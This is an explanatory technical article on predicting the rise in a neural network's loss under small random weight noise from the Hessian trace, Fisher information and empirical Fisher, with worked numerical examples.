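# Predicting the effect of small weight perturbations on a neural network's likelihood from loss curvature and the empirical Fisher information

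## Likelihood, weight noise and the shape of the loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives high probability to a body of example data. Adding a small random number to every weight usually lowers that probability, on both the training examples and fresh data. The size of the drop depends mostly on the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the network's average error bends upward as the weights move away from their trained values. Once the curvature has been measured, a short formula can estimate the drop without adding any noise. The approach goes back at least to 1989, when Yann LeCun and colleagues used it in a method for deleting weights. The formula is an approximation, and it took some work to find out how it fails.

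### Probability, loss and perplexity

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Both first compute a score for each label. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one. In an example from the tutorial *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (2025), which has a vocabulary of three tokens, softmax turns scores of 10.3, 7.6 and 9.9 into probabilities of about 0.576, 0.039 and 0.386.

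The loss on a single prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what came next. The loss is 0.55 if the first of the three tokens is the right one, 0.95 if it is the third, and 3.25 if it is the second, to which the network gave very little probability. A network that gave the right answer probability 1 would have a loss of zero. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates the loss for the sentence "I really like chocolate" by looking up the probability that the model gave to each token after the ones before it, taking minus the logarithm of each, and averaging. That average, per token for a language model and per example for a classifier, is the loss L, also called average negative log-likelihood, cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

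L is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Each extra nat of loss reduces the probability of the right answer by a factor of e, about 2.72. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, define it as the inverse probability of a text, normalised for length by taking the Nth root, where N is the number of tokens. One of their examples uses a language of three colour words and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that assigns each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on this text, or a loss of 1.10 nats. A model that assigns 0.8 to red and 0.1 to each of the other colours has a perplexity of 1.89, or a loss of 0.64 nats.

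Real text gives larger numbers. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. Perplexity was 962 for the model that ignores context, 170 for the one that uses the previous word and 109 for the one that uses the previous two. The corresponding average losses are 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69 nats per word.

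Raising the loss by 0.05 nats per token multiplies perplexity by about 1.05. The effect on a single token is negligible, lowering a probability of 0.50 to 0.476. Over a thousand tokens, the increase adds up to 50 nats and lowers the probability of the whole passage by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹.

OpenAI's loss figures give another sense of scale. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers should use this loss as a common measure of progress, and publishes OpenAI's own record. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Weight noise that raised a model's loss on that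 code by 0.05 nats would cancel more than two years of progress at the earlier rate, or about four months at the later one.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, the perplexities of two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the published scores may not correct for this change. Noise experiments avoid this problem because they change only the values of the weights and keep the network's design, vocabulary and test text the same.

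Training lowers the loss on the training data in particular, and a network can do well there partly by memorising. Jurafsky and Martin therefore ask for a test set that does not overlap with the training set. If test sentences leak into training, a problem called data contamination, the model gives them artificially high probabilities. Even without a leak, a researcher who tests repeatedly on the same data will slowly tune the model to it, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend a separate development set for everyday use and one or very few runs on the test set. The held-out loss is the loss on data that played no part in training, and a prediction from curvature has to match the change in this loss.

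### Weight noise

Weight noise means adding to each weight an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If w is the vector of all the weights, the noisy network has weights w + δ, where each entry of δ is one of these draws.

Noise that changes each weight only slightly can still be large in total. With a billion weights and σ = 0.001, about two thirds of the weights move by less than 0.001, and only about six hundred move by more than 0.005. Yet the length of the whole noise vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is close to σ times the square root of the number of weights, or about 32. This length barely varies between draws because the variations in a billion independent squares largely average out.

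Although the noise vector has length 32, its typical movement along any one direction chosen before drawing the noise is only 0.001. The length comes from combining movements of about 0.001 along each of a billion perpendicular directions. A random step of this length may therefore barely change the network, whereas a step of the same length along a single bad direction would wreck almost any network.

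Whether σ = 0.001 is large also depends on the size of the weights. It is 5 per cent of a typical weight in a layer where weights are around 0.02, but half of a typical weight where they are around 0.002. Some experiments therefore scale the noise to the magnitude of each weight, as in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), where σ = 0.01 would move each weight by about one per cent. Values of σ from the two schemes are not directly comparable, and the curvature has to be rescaled to match the noise.

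### A bowl with two weights

Suppose a network had only two weights, a and b, and a loss of L = 2 + 50a² + ½b². The loss surface is a long, narrow bowl with its lowest point at a = 0, b = 0, where the loss is 2 nats. Moving a by 0.1 from the bottom adds 0.5 nats, a hundred times more than the 0.005 nats added by moving b the same distance.

The gradient g is the list of slopes, one per weight. Here the slopes are 100a and b, both zero at the bottom of the bowl. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which measure how each slope changes as each weight moves. The slope along a grows by 100 per unit of a, the slope along b grows by 1 per unit of b, and moving one weight doesn't change the other's slope. So H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

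If the bowl is turned by 45 degrees, so that the steep direction is the one in which a and b increase together, its shape stays the same, but H now has 50.5 in both diagonal entries and 49.5 in both off-diagonal entries. Moving either weight alone by 0.1 adds about 0.25 nats. Moving both by equal amounts, with a total step of 0.1, adds 0.5 nats if they increase together but only 0.005 if one increases and the other decreases. The diagonal entries alone don't show this difference.

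The eigenvalues of H describe the bowl's shape regardless of its orientation. They are the curvatures along the bowl's own axes, here 100 and 1, and the full list of them is called the spectrum. The trace of H is the sum of its diagonal entries, and it always equals the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 101 both before the turn (100 + 1) and after it (50.5 + 50.5). The trace can therefore be found without finding the axes. This is useful for a network with a billion weights, whose Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries and would fill about four million terabytes at four bytes each.

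According to *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026), at a minimum of the loss the largest eigenvalue measures the worst change that a small step can cause, while the trace measures the change to expect from small random noise with the same spread in every direction. In the two-weight bowl they are nearly equal, 100 and 101. In a large network the trace can be much larger, because it adds up millions of modest curvatures.

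According to Grosse's lecture notes *Taylor Approximations*, the Hessian of a real network usually has some large positive eigenvalues, some small positive ones, some small negative ones and many zeros during training. The loss curves downward in directions with negative eigenvalues. Large negative eigenvalues disappear early because training quickly moves downhill along those directions. The zeros arise because the network has more weights than the task needs, so some combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss.

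Zero curvature does not guarantee a flat loss, though. Grosse's example is −w⁴ at w = 0, where the second derivative is zero but the function decreases on both sides. A direction in which the second derivative is zero is called degenerate, whether or not the loss changes at higher order.

The Taylor expansion puts the gradient and the Hessian into one statement about a step δ away from the current weights:

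L(w + δ) = L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The term gᵀδ is the sum of each slope times the change in its weight. The term ½ δᵀHδ is half the curvature along the direction of the step, times the squared length of the step. The remainder shrinks faster than that squared length as the step gets shorter. For the two-weight bowl the remainder is exactly zero, and a step of 0.1 along a from the bottom gives ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, as before. For a real network it is not zero, and dropping it gives the quadratic prediction. Averaged over random noise, the quadratic prediction reduces to a formula in σ and the trace of H. The quadratic range is the set of noise sizes for which this prediction stays close to the measured change.

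### Why anyone wants the prediction

Engineers store weights at low precision to save memory, and rounding shifts every weight a little, much as noise would. The Hessian's trace appears for this reason in *Stabilizing Quantization-Aware Training by Implicit-Regularization on Hessian Matrix* (2025), which is about training networks for low precision. Pruning also perturbs the weights, by setting some of them to zero, and the expansion gives an estimate of how much each deletion raises the loss. Some methods estimate uncertainty by sampling many networks from a Gaussian around the trained weights and measuring how much their answers differ, and the curvature helps set the Gaussian's width. A network that tolerates coarse weights takes fewer digits to write down, so the noise it can tolerate is one measure of how much information its weights hold.

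Many papers use the same curvature to study whether networks in flat regions of the loss do better on new data. This is separate from how much weight noise changes the loss, because noise can barely affect a network with a poor held-out loss and greatly increase the loss of one that does very well.

### Two ways for the prediction to fail

The first is to use the wrong curvature matrix. Because the Hessian is so large, people often replace it with a matrix that takes less computation, usually a relative of the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives. The accuracy of the replacement depends on the network and the data. For a network with a squared-error loss, *TPV* (2025) splits the Hessian into a part built from first derivatives of the outputs and a part that weights the second derivatives of the outputs by the prediction errors. The first part alone is close to the Hessian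 if the errors are small on every training example and the second derivatives are not too big. A language model's errors on ordinary text never get that small, because the next word is not always certain, so this approximation needs checking there. Pruning methods commonly make a similar substitution, but according to *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) it is not accurate enough to capture the second-order change in loss, and the method in that paper uses the actual second derivatives instead.

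The second mistake is to use noise too large for the quadratic expansion. Take a single weight with loss ½w² + 100w⁴. At w = 0.01, the quadratic prediction misses about 2 per cent of the rise in loss. At w = 0.1, the true rise is three times the prediction, even though the curvature used at the minimum is exact.

ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, create a further difficulty because the loss has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a theorem about noise on every parameter of a transformer, and handles this difficulty by taking σ so small that, with high probability, no unit switches. This condition is strict for a large network, where some unit is always near its switching point on some input, and it is probably stricter than necessary in practice.

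An experimenter can tell the two failures apart by measuring the average rise in loss at several values of σ. As σ shrinks, the ratio of measured to predicted rise approaches one if the matrix is right and the noise was merely too large, but it settles at some other value if the matrix is wrong. Wherever the gradient is not zero, the test becomes harder at very small σ, because the average rise shrinks with the square of σ while the scatter between noise draws shrinks only in proportion to σ. Detecting the rise then takes a great many draws.

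## The second-order prediction for random noise

The Taylor expansion estimates how much a particular step changes the loss. With random weight noise, the step isn't known in advance, so the useful predictions are the average change in loss over many draws and how far a single draw typically falls from that average. Both follow from the expansion in a few lines of algebra.

### The average rise

Write δᵢ for the noise on weight i, gᵢ for the slope of the loss along that weight, and Hᵢⱼ for the entry of the Hessian in row i and column j. Without its remainder, the expansion is

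L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

The slopes and curvatures belong to the trained network and stay the same from draw to draw, so only the δs need averaging. The average of δᵢ is zero, which removes the whole gradient term. For two different weights the average of δᵢδⱼ is also zero, because the draws are independent and the positive and negative products cancel. This removes every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian. Only the terms with i = j survive. The average of δᵢ² is the variance σ², so each of these terms contributes ½σ²Hᵢᵢ, and their sum is

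average rise ≈ ½σ² tr(H)

In the two-weight bowl, where the trace is 101, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.505 nats on average. The turned bowl has the same trace and so the same average rise. Doubling σ quadruples the rise. Uniform noise with the same variance gives the same average, so the noise need not be Gaussian.

Some papers leave out the factor of one half. *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) gives the rise in loss as σ² tr(H). The omission is harmless when σ is a hyperparameter that will be tuned anyway, but it doubles the predicted rise.

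Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked the formula on a small fully connected network, the language model BERT, and a network for graph data. They fully trained each network, added Gaussian noise to its weights 100 times at each of several values of σ, and averaged the rise in loss. The trace formula came within 3 per cent of the measured rises, which were a few hundredths of a unit of loss. The test was fairly easy, because σ ran only from 0.020 to 0.030 for the small network and from 0.0070 to 0.0080 for BERT, and both the loss and the trace came from the training data.

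### The gradient and the average

The second-order prediction for the average change in loss doesn't require the gradient to be zero, though many derivations assume this by starting from a minimum of the loss. If the slope lowers the loss by 0.01 nats for a step δ, it raises the loss by 0.01 nats for the opposite step −δ, which is equally likely. The slope therefore cancels out of the average however steep it is, and *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) proves the result for arbitrary weights. This matters for held-out loss, because training directly pushes the gradient towards zero only on the training data.

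An experimenter can also make the cancellation exact by using each noise vector twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted from them. The average of the two losses then has no gradient term, even for a single pair. Zhang and colleagues use this approach in their training method.

The argument requires noise with a mean of zero. If a procedure rounded every weight down, the average step would not be zero, and the prediction would have to include the slope along that step. Pruning also requires a slope term, because deleting a weight moves it by a known amount in a known direction.

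### Noise that differs between weights

Suppose that weight i receives noise with its own standard deviation sᵢ. The average of δᵢ² is now sᵢ², and the prediction becomes

average rise ≈ ½ Σᵢ sᵢ²Hᵢᵢ

In the unturned bowl, noise of 0.01 on the steep weight adds 0.005 nats to the loss, and so does noise of 0.1 on the shallow one. The shallow weight can take ten times as much noise for the same increase in loss.

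The noise is often proportional to the weight, with sᵢ = σ|wᵢ|, and the predicted rise in loss is then ½σ² Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. This equals ½σ² times the trace of the matrix with entries |wᵢ||wⱼ|Hᵢⱼ, which *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* calls the adaptive Hessian. The paper defines average sharpness as the measured rise divided by σ², which tends to half this trace as σ shrinks.

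A network with two weights, u and v, shows why the noise should be scaled to the size of each weight. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v. If the input and target are both 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)², and any u and v whose product is 1 fit perfectly. The curvature at these points is v² along u and u² along v, so the trace is 2 when u = v = 1 and 100.01 when u = 10 and v = 0.1. Noise with σ = 0.01 on both weights raises the loss by about 0.0001 in the first network and about 0.005 in the second, although both compute the same function. If σ is instead 1% of each weight's magnitude, the sum Σᵢ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ is 2 for both networks, and the predicted increase is 0.0001 for both. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* analyzes larger networks of this kind. In ReLU networks, too, one layer's weights can be scaled up and the next layer's scaled down without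 changing the function.

Neither prediction is better in general. The lopsided network really is more fragile under noise of fixed size, so it would degrade more on a chip that stored all weights with the same absolute error.

Noise can also be correlated, so that some weights tend to move together. The covariance matrix Σ holds the average of δᵢδⱼ in row i and column j. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian then also contribute, and the average rise is ½ tr(HΣ), the form that Zhang and colleagues use. This is half the sum of the products of matching entries of H and Σ.

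The turned bowl, whose Hessian has 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it, shows how much correlation can matter. Let each weight receive noise of standard deviation 0.1:

| Noise on the two weights | Average rise (nats) |
|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0.505 |
| The same draw for both | 1.0 |
| Opposite draws | 0.01 |

Each weight moves by the same typical amount in all three rows, so a prediction using only the diagonal of the Hessian would be 0.505 every time. This matters in practice when the noise comes from a Gaussian fitted to the curvature, because the weights in such a Gaussian are usually correlated.

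### How much single draws differ

The gradient term averages to zero over the noise, but it is generally nonzero for a single draw. It is a sum of independent terms gᵢδᵢ, each with variance σ²gᵢ², so its variance is σ²|g|², where |g| is the length of the gradient.

The variance of the curvature term is easiest to compute from the noise's components along the eigenvectors of the Hessian. Independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ on every weight has the same distribution in any rotated coordinates, so these components are also independent, each with standard deviation σ. The curvature term is the sum over the eigenvectors of ½λᵢ times the squared component, where λᵢ is the curvature along eigenvector i. The square of a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ has variance 2σ⁴, so each eigenvector contributes ¼λᵢ² × 2σ⁴, or ½σ⁴λᵢ², to the variance. The total is ½σ⁴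 tr(H²), because the trace of H² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

Reversing the sign of the noise reverses the gradient term and leaves the curvature term alone, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add:

variance of the rise ≈ σ²|g|² + ½σ⁴ tr(H²)

Here the bell shape does matter. Noise of another shape with the same σ has the same average rise but generally a different variance.

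If two networks are each at a minimum of the loss with a Hessian trace of 1000, the predicted average rise in loss from noise with σ = 0.01 is ½ × 0.0001 × 1000 = 0.05 nats for both. The prediction is the same even if one network's trace comes from a single eigenvalue of 1000 and the other's comes from a million eigenvalues of 0.001.

In the network with a single steep direction, the rise in loss depends on one random number, the component of the noise along that direction. The standard deviation across draws is about 0.07 nats, larger than the average rise. About two thirds of draws raise the loss by less than 0.05 nats, and about one in twenty raises it by more than 0.19. In the network with a million shallow directions, the standard deviation is about 0.00007 nats. Nearly every draw raises the loss by between 0.0498 and 0.0502 nats, because the rise is the sum of a million small independent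 contributions whose variations mostly cancel.

With k equal eigenvalues, the standard deviation of the predicted loss change across noise draws is √(2/k) times the average. This ratio shrinks as k grows, which is why different draws on large networks often give similar loss changes, and why three or four draws can be enough to estimate the average. *The Goldilocks zone* (2018) makes the related point that, under some assumptions about a high-dimensional weight space, the sum of squared eigenvalues is proportional to the variance of the curvature between directions, while the trace is the total curvature.

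A large number of weights doesn't guarantee close agreement, though. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and a million others share the remaining 900 of the trace. The steep direction accounts for only a tenth of the average rise but nearly all the scatter, and the standard deviation is 0.007 nats, or 14 per cent of the average. The effective number of directions contributing to the rise is twice the squared average divided by the curvature part of the variance. It is 1 for the network with a single steep direction, 100 for this mixed spectrum and a million for the even one. An experimenter who has already run the noise draws can calculate it with almost no extra work, provided that paired draws have removed the gradient term.

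If they haven't, the gradient can dominate. With the mixed spectrum and a gradient of length 1, noise of σ = 0.01 gives an average rise of 0.05 nats and a scatter from the gradient of 0.01 nats. Averaging four draws reduces the error from that scatter to a tenth of the rise. At σ = 0.001, the average rise is 0.0005 nats and the scatter is 0.001 nats, twice the rise, so the same relative accuracy takes 400 draws.

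### Random directions and the worst direction

At a minimum of the loss in a network with d weights, a step of length r in a random direction raises the loss by ½r² tr(H)/d on average, where tr(H)/d is the average eigenvalue of the Hessian H. A step of the same length in the worst direction raises it by ½r² times the largest eigenvalue.

The mixed spectrum above has about a million weights, an average eigenvalue of 0.001 and a largest eigenvalue of 100. Noise with σ = 0.01 has a length of about 10 and raises the loss by 0.05 nats. A step along the steepest direction raises the loss by the same amount after a distance of only 0.032, which is about 300 times shorter. At a length of 10, the formula would give a rise of 5,000 nats for that step, but the quadratic approximation would have failed long before then.

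The network still tolerates random noise because the noise moves it only about 0.01 along the steep direction, which accounts for 0.005 of the 0.05 nats. A large network can therefore easily have both a sharp worst case and a high tolerance to noise.

The gap between the worst step and random noise is even wider away from a minimum. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* shows that the worst small step then follows the gradient, and the increase in loss is proportional to the step's length. The average increase from random noise still grows with the square of the length. Making the step ten times shorter therefore makes the increase ten times smaller in the worst direction and a hundred times smaller on average. The perturbation sizes in the paper's experiments on image classifiers are consistent with this, at 5 to 20 per cent of each weight for random noise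 but at most 0.1 to 0.4 per cent for the worst-step search.

To measure the worst curvature without the slope, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* adds the losses after equal steps in opposite directions, subtracts twice the loss at the starting point, and searches for the direction that maximizes the result. This search needs many probe directions and gradient ascent, and it can miss the true maximum. Estimating the average curvature takes only random draws.

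*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* trained 200 simple networks, built from products of pairs of weights, on the same kind of regression task with different learning rates and starting points. After the Hessian was rescaled for the size of the weights, its trace could be larger in one network than in another while its largest eigenvalue was smaller. The largest eigenvalue is therefore a poor substitute for the trace in predicting the effect of random noise, even when comparing networks that differ only in how they were trained.

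### When the trace is negative

A negative trace means that the weights are not at a minimum of the loss in question, because no eigenvalue is negative at an exact minimum. It also means that the negative curvatures together outweigh the positive ones, so small random noise lowers the loss on average. With curvatures of 1 and −3, for example, noise of σ = 0.1 changes the loss by an average of ½ × 0.01 × (−2) = −0.01 nats. Steps either way along the direction of negative curvature tend to lower the loss. Better weights therefore exist nearby, and more training on that data would probably find some.

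The Hessian's trace can be zero even where the loss is curved. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (2022) considers a saddle, a point where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, whose upward and downward curvatures cancel exactly. The curvature averaged over random directions is zero, so the landscape looks flat, but the variation between individual draws reveals the saddle. With eigenvalues of 100 and −100 and σ = 0.01, the average change is zero, but individual draws have a standard deviation of 0.01 nats.

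Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain the small negative eigenvalues of trained networks by picturing the loss as a valley whose walls get steeper or gentler along its floor. If the weights rest slightly up the wall, moving along the valley towards a gentler stretch lowers the loss, and the curvature in that direction can be negative. On the floor, that curvature is zero. This explanation implies that the negative eigenvalues shrink in proportion to the training loss. Wei and Schwab tested this on a network with 6,220 weights and 500 images of handwritten digits, and found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues was nearly proportional to the training loss. Negative eigenvalues of this kind are too small to turn the trace negative in a well-fitted network.

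Language models don't fit their data so closely. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. The estimate used only ten iterations of the algorithm, and the paper calls the plotted spectrum only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. The result is good evidence that the model is not at a minimum for that text, but it doesn't determine the sign of the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

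Whether the trace can be negative also depends on the type of unit. For the cross-entropy loss, the part of the Hessian built from first derivatives of the outputs never has negative eigenvalues, so a negative trace has to come from the part with second derivatives. Dauphin and colleagues point out that the diagonal of this second part is zero in practice for ReLU networks. In a plain ReLU network, the output changes linearly with any single weight until some unit switches on or off. The computed trace therefore can't be negative, though noise large enough to switch units can change the loss in ways the trace leaves out. Smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as GELU, have nonzero second derivatives on the diagonal, and these can have either sign.

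A fall in the loss after a single random draw is weak evidence that the trace is negative. In the example with a gradient of length 1 and σ = 0.001, the trace is +1000, yet nearly a third of single draws lower the loss because they point downhill. Averaging the loss over paired draws of opposite sign would cancel this gradient effect and show the sign of the trace.

### Earlier work on training with noise

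In the early 1990s researchers were using the same expansion to explain why noise during training can help a network. Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, were interested in analogue chips, whose arithmetic is inexact. For noise proportional to each weight, they found two extra terms in the average error. One involves squared first derivatives and always raises the error. The other multiplies the network's errors by second derivatives and can lower it. They trained with noise of up to 40 per cent, and noted that the expansion no longer holds quantitatively at that level.

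Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied noise on the inputs. Averaged over small noise, the training error equals the ordinary error plus a penalty, which again has a second-derivative term that can be negative. Bishop showed that this term vanishes, to the order of the noise variance, at the minimum of the total error, so it can be dropped during training. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, extended the analysis to noise on outputs, weights and weight updates. Weight noise favoured networks whose outputs vary smoothly with their weights, but in An's simulations it improved performance on new data for a classification problem and not for a regression problem.

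Bishop's simplification depends on training having reached the minimum of the noisy error. Dauphin and colleagues found that the second-derivative term still had a marked effect for weight noise on modern image classifiers. Penalizing only the first-derivative part of the trace raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 per cent, while penalizing the full trace did little. A prediction for a network as it stands can't assume the network is at that minimum, so it has to include the full trace or show that the second-derivative part is small.

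## The Hessian, the Fisher information and the empirical Fisher

The usual approximations to the Hessian are the Gauss–Newton matrix G, the Fisher information F and the empirical Fisher F_emp. For a softmax classifier, G and F are the same matrix, and the Hessian equals that matrix plus a residual term. F_emp equals F only if the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A network can predict well and still have an F_emp several times larger or smaller than F.

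### Splitting the Hessian

Researchers call the scores that enter softmax logits. Write z for the logits on one input, p for the resulting probabilities and y for the label that occurred. The loss on this example is

ℓ = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z_y

The slope of the loss ℓ along logit k is the network's error on label k, which is pₖ − 1 for the observed label and pₖ for any other. The second derivatives of ℓ with respect to the logits form a matrix C with pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere. C does not depend on the observed label, because that label enters the loss only through the linear term −z_y.

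The logits in turn depend on the weights. Let J be the table of first derivatives of the logits, with one row per logit and one column per weight, and let ∇²zₖ be the matrix of second derivatives of logit k with respect to the weights. Applying the chain rule twice and averaging over examples gives

H = average of JᵀCJ + average of Σₖ (error on label k) × ∇²zₖ

The first average is G, which equals the whole Hessian if the logits are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression. The second average is the residual term, R, the only part that can have negative eigenvalues.

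### Labels drawn from the network

The gradient of the loss on one example is Jᵀ(p − e_y), where e_y is a vector with 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. The gradient's outer product with itself is Jᵀ(p − e_y)(p − e_y)ᵀJ. The Fisher information averages this matrix over the inputs in the data and, for each input, over labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities.

Only the middle factor depends on the label. Its average over labels drawn from p is diag(p) − ppᵀ, the covariance matrix of the one-hot label vector, where diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. This matrix is C, so F is the average of JᵀCJ, which is G. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) proves that F = G for a wider family of losses that includes squared error.

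The two calculations give the same result in the earlier three-token example, where the probabilities are 0.576, 0.039 and 0.386. Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, shows that the trace of C is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.52 here. The squared length of p − e_y is 0.33 if the first token comes next, 1.40 if the second does and 0.71 if the third does. The average of these three values, weighted by the network's probabilities, is also 0.52. A calculation with the observed token would use only the value for that token.

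### What the Fisher information predicts

Suppose that the labels in the data really had come from the network. Its current weights would then minimise the loss, because no probabilities can predict the network's labels better than its own. A step δ would raise this imaginary loss by the KL divergence between the original and the perturbed predictions:

KL = average over x of Σ_y p_w(y|x) [log p_w(y|x) − log p_{w+δ}(y|x)]

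Here p_w(y|x) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to label y on input x. The divergence is never negative and equals zero at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero for any w, even the weights of an untrained network.

The second derivatives come from an identity that holds for each label:

−∇² log p = (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ − ∇²p / p

Averaging over labels drawn from p turns the first term on the right into F. In the second term the factor p cancels, leaving the sum of ∇²p over all labels. The probabilities always add up to one, so that sum is zero. The expansion is therefore

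KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

and weight noise changes the predictions by an average KL divergence of about ½σ² tr(F). Martens shows that reversing the order of the two distributions leaves this term unchanged. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, give the expansion without the factor ½, which would double the prediction. They also point out that F depends on the data only through the inputs, so anyone can measure it on unlabelled examples.

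The change in the actual loss has one more part. Let q(y|x) be the frequency with which label y really follows input x. For any step δ,

loss change = KL + average over x of Σ_y [q(y|x) − p_w(y|x)] [log p_w(y|x) − log p_{w+δ}(y|x)]

Expanding the last part gives the gradient term gᵀδ and the residual term ½δᵀRδ. The gradient term averages to zero over random noise, so the average rise in loss is ½σ² tr(F) + ½σ² tr(R). The first term measures how far the noise moves the predictions. The second depends on whether the noise tends to move them towards the true frequencies or away from them.

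Small individual errors are sufficient for H ≈ G but not necessary. If q and p are equal for every input, R is zero, even if the network's error on any single example is large. For example, a language model that gives a word a probability of 0.7 makes an error of 0.3 or 0.7 in size on that word every time. If the word follows 70 per cent of the time in that context, the errors average to zero, and so does their contribution to R.

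### Labels from the data

The empirical Fisher averages the same outer products over the labels that occur in the data. With enough examples, it differs from F by

F_emp − F = average over x of Σ_y [q(y|x) − p_w(y|x)] × (outer product of the gradient for label y)

In the trace of F_emp minus the Fisher information, each label contributes its squared gradient length, weighted by how much more often it occurs than the network predicts. Labels that the network considers unlikely usually have the longest gradients. These labels occur more often than predicted when the network is overconfident, so F_emp tends to be too large. When the network is underconfident, they occur less often than predicted, and F_emp tends to be too small.

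*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) gives two conditions under which F_emp, F and H converge to one another at the minimum as the number of examples grows. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true conditional probabilities, and there must be enough data for training to find it.

The name "empirical Fisher" causes some of the confusion. It suggests a sampling estimate of F, with one label per input in place of an average over labels, but the labels in F_emp come from the data rather than from the model. Many statisticians also use "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning papers call the Fisher, which is computed from real inputs and labels from the model, so readers have to check where the labels came from.

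F_emp is formally a Gauss–Newton matrix too, which is one argument for using it. We get it by counting softmax as part of the network instead of the loss and treating the probability of the observed label as linear in the weights. But as Kunstner and colleagues explain, this choice discards the curvature of softmax and keeps only that of the logarithm. The discarded term is multiplied by the slope of −log p, which is never zero for a probability p, so the term doesn't have to vanish even when the fit is perfect.

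### One logit worked in full

Take a model whose only weight is a logit z. It answers yes with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and no otherwise. Suppose that the model says 0.9, so that z = 2.197, while yes occurs 70 per cent of the time in the data. The average loss is

L = log(1 + eᶻ) − 0.7z

which is 0.765 nats here, against 0.611 at the best possible z. The slope is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The second derivative is p(1 − p) = 0.09, and the true frequency doesn't affect it.

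The gradient for a single example is −0.1 if the label is yes and 0.9 if it is no. The two Fisher matrices are therefore the single numbers

F = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

F_emp = 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

With noise of σ = 0.5 on z, H and F both predict an average rise of ½ × 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.011 nats, and F_emp predicts 0.031. The noise leaves the average of 0.7z unchanged and raises the average of log(1 + eᶻ) from 2.3026 to 2.3141, so the true rise is about 0.012 nats. The prediction from H and F is about 3 per cent too low, and the one from F_emp is 2.7 times the true value.

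The same calculation for other pairs of model probability and true frequency, again with σ = 0.5, gives:

| Model | True frequency | H = F | F_emp | Rise predicted from H | Rise predicted from F_emp | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
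| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

All three matrices agree where the model matches the data. In the three rows where the model predicts 0.9, the actual rise in loss is the same, because the true frequency affects only the slope, and the slope's effect averages to zero over the noise. But F_emp changes almost tenfold between those rows.

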